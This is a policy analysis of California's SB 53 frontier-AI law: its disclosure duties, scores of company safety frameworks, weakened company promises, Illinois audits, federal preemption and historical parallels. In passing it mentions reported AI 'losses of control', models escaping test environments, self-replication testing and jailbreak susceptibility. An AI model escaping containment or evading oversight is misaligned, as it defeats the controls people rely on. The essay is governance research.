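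Companies that are frank about danger also give their opponents evidence. The four nonprofits open their complaint with the defendants' own warnings, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". OpenAI gave Bonta's office the figure of more than 80 losses of control, and Bonta put it in the introduction to the complaint.

SB 53's exception for honest and reasonable statements reduces the legal risk of being specific for a company that checks its facts, but it can't remove that risk, because the Unfair Competition Law covers many of the same statements and has no such exception.

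Defenders of disclosure laws reply that a company can't respond to liability by going silent if the law requires it to speak. In 2024, the US Supreme Court held that pure silence is not securities fraud under Rule 10b-5(b), which covers misleading statements, although a half-truth can be. SB 53 closes part of this gap, because a large developer that leaves outside evaluators out of its report on a new model breaks the law even if the rest of the report is true.

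SB 53 limits silence by requiring a developer to cover ten topics, but it does much less to limit vagueness because it doesn't fix how much detail the developer must give. The thin legal frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI have published suggest that companies have noticed this. Regulators can address the problem by asking narrower questions. A developer can answer "How do you approach containment?" with general reassurance, but it has to answer "How many times did a model leave its test environment last quarter?" with a number, and a false number is easy to recognise as false. California could require answers to questions like this in the reports that developers must publish.

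Such a requirement would have to survive in court. xAI has challenged another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to Sokhansanj (2026) in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, the company argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment and forces it to disclose trade secrets. The case is on appeal, and the Open Markets Institute, which supports the law, warns that the outcome could affect transparency rules across the country.

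SB 53 may be more exposed to the free-speech argument than AB 2013 in one respect, because a company's view of its own catastrophic risk is partly opinion, unlike a count of the times a model escaped. In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of a state law that made social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech, partly because the reports required more than plain facts. If courts struck down SB 53's duty to disclose, California could still punish companies for false commercial claims, but a developer could avoid that liability by publishing nothing.

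## Turning leading developers' practice into law for all

A duty to publish matters most for a company that would otherwise publish nothing. A common defence of laws like SB 53, which mostly require what the leading developers were already doing, rests on this point. If the defence is right, such a law can be worth passing even if it doesn't change what Anthropic does now, because it raises standards at weaker companies and stops Anthropic from lowering its own later.

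### The argument for codifying existing practice

SB 53's supporters said openly that the bill copied existing practice. Senator Wiener's office wrote in a California Senate press release that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". Anthropic told lawmakers that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced. Anthropic warned that without a law, labs "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety programmes to compete. In December 2025, it said that under SB 53 these commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable".

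The practices are also supposed to be affordable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company had followed them while growing fast and making a profit, and concluded that "the other large companies in the space can do that as well" (KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*).

For the law to raise the standards of weaker companies, five things have to be true:

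1. leading developers follow the practice;
2. other developers don't;
3. the law covers those other developers;
4. its duties are specific enough to make them change something;
5. the penalty is large enough for them to care.

A law that prevented backsliding could be useful even if every developer were already careful.

### When a minimum standard changes conduct

Economists call this kind of rule a minimum quality standard. Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) describes a market where buyers can't judge quality in advance, so they pay only for average quality. The best sellers then earn too little and leave, which lowers the average. Excluding the worst sellers can therefore make buyers better off, especially when quality is cheap to provide and buyers value it highly. Leland also warned that an industry that sets its own standard will probably set it too high, because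 a high standard keeps out competitors.

Uri Ronnen's *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991) models two firms that choose their quality and then their prices. Without a minimum standard, they choose very different qualities to avoid a price war. A standard forces the weaker firm to improve, and the stronger firm then improves a little to stay ahead. Their products end up more alike, so they compete harder on price, and buyers gain at the stronger firm's expense. But Tommaso Valletti showed in 2000 that a minimum standard can reduce overall welfare if firms instead compete by choosing how much to produce.

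These models apply only loosely to frontier AI, because they assume that buyers pay for quality. A catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the AI system, so customers have little reason to pay for preventing one. This makes a legal minimum more necessary but gives the leading company less reason to improve when the minimum rises.

Suppose that one developer spends $100 million a year on testing and safeguards, and a weaker competitor spends $20 million.

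| Legal minimum | Weaker developer | Stronger developer |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | No change | No change |
| $50 million | Must spend $30 million more | No change, but can't later cut spending below $50 million |
| $120 million | Must spend $100 million more | Must spend $20 million more |

Supporters of codification want the outcome in the middle row, where the law costs the leader nothing and more than doubles its competitor's spending. That outcome depends on the competitor obeying the law. If the competitor has an even chance of a single $1 million fine, ignoring the rule costs it $500,000 on average, while obeying costs $30 million. At those odds, the fine would have to exceed $60 million for obeying to be cheaper. A $1 million fine can enforce only inexpensive duties, such as publication.

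SB 53 sets no minimum level of spending or safety, so it is closest to the first row, with an added duty to publish. Leland's worry about standards that are too high hardly applies, because the law exempts small companies from most duties and so does little to keep out competitors. Anthropic did try to influence the standard by publishing its own proposal while states were debating their bills. CSIS ranks that proposal as one of the two lightest of the nine sets of rules it compared. Unlike SB 53, the proposal contained no security measures.

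### How good the leading practice is

The December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues is the most detailed assessment of what the law copies. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them with safeguards and security, and governance. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving firm promises higher scores than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

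| Company | Overall | Risk treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 21% | 20% |
| Best provision on every criterion | 54% | 54% | 75% |

The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, because it draws on industries that have had decades to develop their methods. The scores are based only on what companies wrote down. SaferAI, which produced the benchmark, also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%. Even so, the best framework that a legislature could have copied in 2025 met about a third of the benchmark.

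The scores also don't clearly separate leading developers from lagging ones. Google DeepMind scored only four points more than xAI. Google DeepMind does better in the Future of Life Institute's index, which also counts research and testing.

Leading companies don't always follow their own frameworks either. The institute recorded that Anthropic and Meta had implemented most of theirs, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still implementing theirs two years after the Seoul summit. It also found that OpenAI had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents. SB 53's duty to report incidents to the state therefore required more of OpenAI than its own policy did, so the law does not purely copy existing practice.

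There is less doubt that other developers do worse. Twenty companies have signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to publish a framework. Stelling and colleagues list six of them that had not published one, including Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai). DeepSeek never promised to publish one.

### What changed after SB 53

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks promise by promise and classified each important change as stronger, weaker or new. Language models did much of the classification and Zhu settled the disputed cases, so no second person has independently checked the results.

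The table below uses Zhu's counts, in which "weaker" includes promises that a company removed or moved to a less binding document. The coverage columns refer to SB 53's duties for large developers and the EU's duties for models with systemic risk. Some entries are uncertain because companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use.

| Developer | Does SB 53 cover it? | Does the EU Act? | Framework before 2026 | What changed around or after SB 53's start |
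|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 2023 | Separate legal framework; voluntary policy has 56 promises weaker, 4 stronger, 26 new |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 2023 | Separate legal framework in May 2026 |
| Google | Probably | Yes | Yes, since 2024 | 6 weaker, 10 stronger, 11 new |
| Meta | Probably | Yes | Yes, since 2025 | 11 weaker, 13 stronger, 57 new |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 2025 | Statement of compliance in December 2025; then 24 weaker, 10 stronger, 10 new |
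| Amazon | If a model exceeds 10^26 operations | If a model exceeds 10^25 | Yes | Zhu found no new numbered version |
| Microsoft | If a model exceeds 10^26 | If a model exceeds 10^25 | Yes | 9 weaker, 4 stronger, 8 new |
| Mistral | No, on outside estimates | If a model exceeds 10^25 | No | Nothing public by June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | No, on 2025 estimates | If it offers a model above 10^25 in the EU | No | Nothing public by June 2026 |
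| Moonshot | Unclear | If it offers a model above 10^25 in the EU | No | No public framework known |

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, lists twelve companies with published frameworks. Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot (the Chinese developer of the Kimi models) are not among them. No company in the table clearly published its first framework because of SB 53. The law's influence is easier to see at xAI and Meta, which already had public frameworks.

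### xAI and Meta

xAI (2025) published a draft framework in February 2025 and planned to update it within three months, but took six. In July, it released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised to share its test results, as Stelling and colleagues point out. When Newsom signed SB 53 that September, Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, named xAI as a company that should take heed of the new law.

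xAI (2025) then issued a new version dated 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, with a statement that it "complies with" the act. For a company that had missed its own deadline by three months, the legal deadline is the obvious explanation.

The content changed much less. Zhu found nine important changes between the August and December versions: one weaker, three stronger and five new. xAI, which scored 16%, declared its framework compliant after only nine important changes, which suggests that the duty was not very demanding.

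The June 2026 revision was much larger. xAI (2026) adopted terms from the EU code, so European law seems to have influenced the revision too, but xAI weakened more promises than it strengthened. SB 53 requires a justification for any material change, and Zhu found none published, so xAI may have broken the law. However, xAI could argue that none of the 44 changes was material, or Zhu may have missed a published justification. California has not announced a case over the changes.

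SB 53 now prohibits large developers from releasing a new frontier model without a report, as xAI did with Grok 4. Anyone can detect a breach on the day of the release.

Meta is a better example of a company that improved. It replaced its framework in April 2026, three months after SB 53 took effect, and made 57 new promises, far more than any other company in Zhu's study. The new version covers loss of control, which SB 53 lists among the possible causes of a catastrophe. Meta also promises to assess the risks of using its models internally and, "as appropriate", to send the authorities a summary. SB 53 requires large developers to send Cal OES this kind of summary, so the law very probably influenced that passage.

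It is harder to say how much of the rest Meta owes to the law. Meta also had a new flagship model, Muse Spark, and the EU was about to gain the power to fine the company. The Future of Life Institute moved Meta from sixth place to fourth in its ranking, but raised the company's grade only from D to D+. The institute's reviewers still wanted measurable thresholds and a way to audit whether Meta follows the framework.

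The same index moved xAI from fourth to seventh and gave it an F. The evidence sheets list xAI's August 2025 framework, which the company had already replaced, though the nine changes in the replacement would probably not have raised its grade.

### Developers that escape

A well-funded lab with few customers can avoid most of SB 53. If an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. Investors have given far more than that to labs with no product. For example, Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, reportedly raised $2 billion in 2025.

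If such a lab trained a model above the threshold, it would have only the light duties of a smaller developer because its revenue is low, and SB 53's fines don't enforce those duties. If it never released the model, it wouldn't have to publish even basic facts about it.

The computing threshold excludes other developers. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), outside estimates put Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere below SB 53's threshold in July 2026. Cohere has the lowest score in Stelling and colleagues' study, and Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's index. SB 53 therefore probably does not cover the two companies that most need to improve.

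The EU can regulate Mistral, which signed the EU's code of practice. Mistral's last place is weak evidence against European law, because the institute relied on public material and a survey that Mistral did not answer, while developers submit their frameworks under the code to the AI Office in confidence. The institute's evidence also ends two months before the office could fine anyone.

Opponents of SB 53 used DeepSeek as their example. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the law would not cover DeepSeek's latest models, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek is regulated in China, where public-facing AI services must pass a security assessment before release, though the rules focus mainly on content and ordinary security (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI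 Emergency Preparedness in China*). The company also signed a Chinese industry pledge to test its models and has reportedly tested them for hacking and self-replication, but it did not publish the results.

Even if DeepSeek crossed both of SB 53's thresholds, California would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the state. People who have downloaded DeepSeek's models could also keep using them whatever a court ordered. CSIS notes that SB 53 places duties only on developers, so an American cloud company that offers DeepSeek's models has no duties under the law.

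Other countries fill little of this gap. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer of their own, counting the EU as one, and found that only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. European rules could affect other countries if they change the model itself, since a company usually sells the same model everywhere. But a company can easily prepare extra documents for Europe alone, so documentation rules are less likely to have this effect.

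Defenders can reply that developers below the threshold have less capable models, which are less likely to cause a catastrophe. This is a reasonable argument for exempting a small lab with an old model. It is weaker for a lab that stays below the threshold only by training efficiently because, as the Carnegie Endowment points out, better training methods could produce more dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations. It doesn't justify the revenue threshold at all, since having few customers doesn't make a developer's model safer.

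### Low standards and backsliding

Critics argue that writing current practice into law locks in a low standard, because companies that meet the legal minimum can tell customers and officials that they have done enough. METR (2025) has published a free framework template, based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53, with example wording and blanks to fill in. METR warns that the template may not be fully compliant and says it does not consider the contents state of the art or enough to reduce risks to acceptable levels. A weak developer could still use the template to produce a plausible document without changing how it builds models.

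SB 53 can't freeze companies at a particular level of safety, since it doesn't set one. Anthropic praised it for "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures". But that flexibility also undermines the claim that the law prevents backsliding, because a company can rewrite its framework to lower its standards as well as to raise them. Several companies lowered theirs this way when they weakened their promises to pause.

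Zhu's data allow a rough check of that claim. For the twelve pairs of versions that Zhu compared, the totals before and after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 are:

| Changes to promises | Before 2026 | From 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker, removed or moved elsewhere | 113 | 117 |
| Stronger | 32 | 45 |
| New | 52 | 121 |

Since SB 53 took effect, new and strengthened promises have outnumbered weakened ones by 166 to 117, whereas weakened ones were ahead before. However, Meta made 70 of the 166 improvements, and without Meta, weakened promises are still slightly ahead, by 106 to 96. A vague new promise also counts as much as a firm one, and the totals include voluntary policies that are not enforceable under SB 53.

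Anthropic's more modest claim was that companies could no longer abandon their commitments quietly. Zhu tested something close to this by checking whether a reader could identify each change from the company's own explanation of the revision. Where a company published an explanation, 60% of the changes before 2026 and 67% of those afterwards could not be fully identified from it. Only eight revisions came with an explanation, so the increase means little, but there is no sign of the improvement that Anthropic predicted. In Anthropic's own February 2026 revision, 58 of 86 changes failed the test. Anthropic lists the changes to its separate legal framework, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so outsiders can't check the list.

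SB 53 guards against some backsliding. A large developer can't legally stop publishing a framework, release a model without a report or hide a reportable incident, however strong the competition becomes. These protections could be valuable even if they have changed nothing so far, because they matter only when a company wants to abandon these practices.

Legislators could make backsliding easier to spot by requiring companies, as Zhu proposes, to list every important change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a promise. A marked-up copy of the old text would be enough, and Anthropic already publishes one for most revisions of its voluntary policy.

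To prevent backsliding, the law would have to set a minimum standard. Legislators could still base it on existing practice by taking the best provision that any company has adopted on each topic. By Stelling and colleagues' measure, such a framework would score 54%, three times the median. Developers could not easily call any provision impossible, because at least one company has already accepted each of them. But Anthropic, at 34%, would also have to change a great deal, and the law would no longer be easy to comply with for the companies whose support helped SB 53 pass.

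## Whether weak first laws lead to stronger ones

Companies that support a law because it is easy to obey will probably oppose a demanding one. If legislatures can pass only easy laws, sceptics have good grounds for saying that governance work achieves little. But a weak law could still be worth passing if it makes a stronger one more likely, or be worse than no law if it has the opposite effect.

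According to the stepping-stone argument, a first law makes a second easier to pass because it produces information about the problem, an agency whose staff understand the problem, and allies who want the law to work. Companies that already comply also have less to lose from an added requirement. Brookings describes California's approach in these terms, as starting with "structured transparency" and building the evidence for later regulation.

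According to the false-assurance argument, a weak law uses up political will. Legislators who have passed something can tell voters they have dealt with the problem, and opponents of a stronger bill can say the existing law needs time to work. Opponents can also ask a higher level of government to make the weak law's requirements the maximum for everyone.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois appears to be a case where weaker first laws led to a stronger one. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), its act uses "the same core regulatory template" as California's and New York's laws. The act also adds the audits that California's legislators had dropped.

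From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks compliance with one section, which requires the company to publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, send the state summaries of internal risks, and avoid false statements. The duty to report incidents and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check them, except for any promises the company's framework makes about handling incidents. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes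 any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority.

The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but frontier AI has no agreed equivalent, so the first auditors will have to improvise. New York City's bias auditors were in a similar position, and some of them tested hiring tools on invented data.

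Auditors are allowed to see everything they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, but the company can make them read the material on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. An auditor with few notes might struggle to defend a finding that the company disputed.

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Cooley (2026) writes that the company must also give "the audit report" to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, but the statute entitles them only to the redacted version. An official who suspected a company of redacting an embarrassing finding as a trade secret would need some other power, such as a subpoena, to read it. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or later.

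Even so, the audits fix a weakness in California's law. An auditor who compares the framework with the company's records should notice a skipped test without a tip from an employee, and the attorney general could then seek a fine. Cooley warns clients that the reports could become "roadmaps for regulators". But a company that promised little in its framework will pass the audit easily.

### How much Illinois owes to California

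The idea of audits did not come from SB 53. In June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, Bommasani and colleagues noted that Illinois policymakers were already considering a bill with annual third-party audits. Illinois also couldn't have relied on official findings about how SB 53 was working, because California won't publish its first yearly summary until January 2027.

California supplied a text that a governor had already signed and companies had adapted to. In 2025, OpenAI had asked Newsom for an easier way to comply. It later endorsed the Illinois bill as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Weeks after the Illinois bill became law, OpenAI also asked California to widen SB 53. Apart from the audit, Illinois requires little more of a company that already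 publishes a framework in California, so the company has less reason to fight the bill.

New York's experience supports the false-assurance argument. Its legislature had passed a ban on releasing dangerous models before SB 53 became law. Governor Hochul then replaced the ban with a near copy of California's text, which she presented as a common benchmark. She might have vetoed or weakened the bill even without SB 53, but California's law gave her a weaker text to copy and made the change easier to defend.

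The Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote counts both New York and Illinois as states that SB 53 inspired. That fairly describes the wording, but one state went further than California and the other scaled back to California's level. The report calls SB 53 "a critical first step" that "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". It recommends that California develop its capacity to evaluate models and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, and argues that the resulting evidence could also inform federal policy.

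This is mostly a forecast of what SB 53 could produce. The report's lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the 2025 study that proposed the approach, so he has some stake in its success. Ziosi and the other contributors write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. That overstates SB 53, under which Cal OES can't demand documents. The state shows small signs of gaining expertise. Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, now works at Cal OES. But another of the report's writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 study, has moved to Anthropic.

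So far, incidents have done more than official reports to create demand for stronger laws. A CSIS analysis that ends in June 2026 found that the full-shutdown requirement had lost support and appeared in none of the newer state bills. A month later, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. They cited the attack on Hugging Face, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

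SB 53's public failure may have helped. Because the law existed, a state official had to tell legislators that it didn't require OpenAI to report the attack, and the legislators could point to a particular definition that needed changing.

Bills that fail can also lead to later laws. Lawfare traces SB 53's success partly to the veto of SB 1047 and the expert report that followed it. Advocates who hold out for a demanding law may therefore help a later law pass even if their own bill fails.

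### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws. It can set minimum requirements and let states add to them, or it can prohibit stricter state rules. If Congress made SB 53 the national maximum, Illinois would lose its audit requirement, and California couldn't adopt the changes that Newsom recommended in November 2026.

ARI argued against using SB 53 as the federal standard in November 2025. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and could update the law fairly easily, whereas Congress can take years to change a statute even when most members agree. ARI also objected that SB 53 grants no emergency powers and doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found. It quoted Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

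The federal proposals since 2025 have all aimed to restrict state laws, but they have come to offer more in return.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state laws | New federal duties for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Moratorium in a budget bill | Ten-year freeze | None |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Lawsuits and limits on federal funding | None |
| March 2026 | White House recommendations to Congress | Override of "cumbersome" laws | A light-touch national framework |
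| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Three-year freeze on laws about developing models | Disclosure of catastrophic risks, audits twice a year |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Uniform national standards to avoid a state patchwork | Audits, incident reports, risk assessments |
| September 2026 | Draft Senate bill | Override | Duty of care; government could block a release |

Congress dropped the moratorium. Republicans revived the idea in November 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), and President Trump issued an order in December. According to CSIS, the order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on funding for states with "onerous" laws. The task force does not appear to have sued over any of the three frontier laws.

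States mostly kept regulating AI after the president's warning. Six months later they were doing so increasingly often, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois then enacted its law despite strong opposition from the administration.

Colorado, by contrast, had already repealed its rules on algorithmic discrimination when the Trump administration singled them out in a July 2026 proposal against state AI laws (Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The rules had imposed a duty of care on developers, so they were more demanding than SB 53, though they dealt with a different kind of harm. Their repeal suggests that a strong first law may not last.

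The June draft came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. If Congress enacted such a freeze in January 2027, it would last until January 2030 and prevent the first two years of Illinois audits. The draft would also have required federal audits twice as often as Illinois does, so the public wouldn't necessarily have been worse off.

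House Democrats rejected the draft federal AI bill within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan then backed the FRONTIER Act, which sets stricter requirements for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

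The Senate draft would go furthest. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The negotiators hadn't published a text or settled how much power the government would have. Such a law would be stricter than any of the state laws it replaced.

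State laws probably helped to increase the concessions needed to pass preemption, because they gave companies a reason to want a single federal rule and gave states something to lose. But Anthropic's Mythos model and the Hugging Face attack made Congress more worried about AI in the same months, and it is hard to separate their effect from that of the state laws. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties cited the attack when they urged Congress to regulate AI quickly while preserving states' ability to oversee the industry, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). Most of them come from states without a frontier AI law, so SB 53 and its copies can't have created this whole alliance.

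### Toxic emissions, medicines and cigarettes

The effects of older laws can be traced over more years. In 1986, two years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, Congress required American factories to report every year how much of about 300 toxic chemicals they released. This requirement, the Toxics Release Inventory, set no limits on emissions, but reported releases fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1995, according to the Environmental Protection Agency. In *Pollution as News* (1995), James Hamilton found that companies listed in the first data lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day it was published, so they had a financial reason to report lower numbers the next year.

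Lower reported numbers don't always mean less pollution. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that, for some chemicals, the reported drop was larger than the measured one. Other regulations also tightened in those years, so it's harder to know how much of the real improvement came from disclosure.

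The US Toxics Release Inventory led to more regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency nearly doubled the list of chemicals in 1994 and later required power plants and mines to report too. It relaxed some reporting requirements in 2006, but Congress reversed that in 2009.

Like the inventory, SB 53 relies on disclosure, but factories had to report comparable quantities that journalists could rank, whereas developers publish long documents that few people can compare. California officials also can't extend SB 53 on their own, as the agency did with the inventory, although New York's new office can write rules. Nobody has an equivalent of an air monitor for AI risk. A yearly count of model escapes from test environments would come closest to the inventory, but companies could reduce that count, too, by defining an escape more narrowly.

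The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 is a better example of a weak law that led to a strong one. It banned adulterated and mislabelled products and made sellers disclose ingredients such as alcohol and morphine, but it didn't require anyone to test a medicine before selling it. Reformers proposed a stronger law in 1933, but their bill stalled for five years. In autumn 1937, a Tennessee company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, and more than 100 people died. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied it contained alcohol. In June 1938, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

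The 1906 act had helped in some ways. The FDA already had inspectors, who recovered 234 of the 240 gallons, and reformers had a bill ready when the public demanded one. But the stronger law came only after 32 years and a mass poisoning, and a similar delay would mean California didn't strengthen SB 53 until 2057.

Like the earlier law, SB 53 punishes false descriptions more clearly than it punishes danger. But an AI disaster could be harder to contain. Inspectors could collect bottles, but nobody can collect every copy of a model once its weights have leaked. An AI catastrophe might also kill far more than 100 people, so advocates shouldn't count on one to produce a better law. The attack on Hugging Face may turn out to be a much less harmful warning.

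Cigarette labels show how a weak law can block stronger ones. In 1966, after tobacco companies had lobbied for a short warning, the United States required each packet to carry one line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Bommasani and colleagues write that weaker federal regulation preempted more assertive efforts by states. South Dakota, for example, had considered a skull and crossbones. In 1998, states obtained a settlement that required tobacco companies to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years, but by then smokers had spent decades with weaker warnings.

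The cigarette case fits the dispute over preemption well but fits the companies less well, because several AI developers have publicised the dangers of their products and asked for regulation, while tobacco companies hid what they knew. Each argument holds in at least one of the three cases, but the cases don't show how often each holds, because people tend to remember the laws that mattered.

### From weak laws to the value of governance work

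California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the Illinois act and the EU AI Act are a poor sample for judging all governance work. New York and Illinois copied most of California's text, so the four laws amount to two designs. Legislators enacted all four before the Hugging Face attack became public, the Illinois act by only ten days, and laws written afterwards may well be stricter. But these four jurisdictions were unusually willing to regulate, and legislators elsewhere may do less.

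Two years is also a very short time in which to judge. Suppose someone initially thinks early AI laws are equally likely to be stepping stones or dead ends, and that each year legislators have a 10% chance of substantially strengthening the laws if they are stepping stones and a 2% chance if they are dead ends. After two years without any strengthening, the probability that the laws are stepping stones falls only from 50% to 46%. If this person counts the Illinois audits as a strengthening, the probability instead rises from 50% to 83%.

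The figures are invented, but they show that the answer depends much more on how people interpret Illinois than on the lack of progress elsewhere. Someone who thinks Illinois would have required audits anyway should stay close to 50%. The EU is just as hard to classify, because the regulation that gave the AI Office new powers in 2026 also delayed many of the AI Act's other rules.

People who call a law weak may also be comparing it with different things.

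| SB 53 compared with | Result | What the comparison is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| No law | A modest gain, mainly in disclosure and enforceable promises | Judging whether passing the law helped |
| SB 1047 as the legislature passed it | A large loss, including the release ban and audits | Judging how much opponents won |
| What safety requires | Far too little | Judging whether the public can rely on the law |

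Comparing the laws with having no law is the relevant way to judge whether governance work achieves anything, but it is hard to know what would have happened without them. Without SB 53, New York might have kept a stricter law or had none, and Congress might have faced less resistance to a freeze on state rules. Someone choosing a career also needs to know how much one more person would add, which can't be inferred from the average result of past work. The laws' weakness could mean that extra effort would be wasted, or that a few additional capable people could improve them a great deal.

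Sceptics often use the third comparison, and by that standard they are right about SB 53. But those who recommend technical research instead have to judge it by the same standard, and technical researchers can't yet show that the most capable models are safe either.
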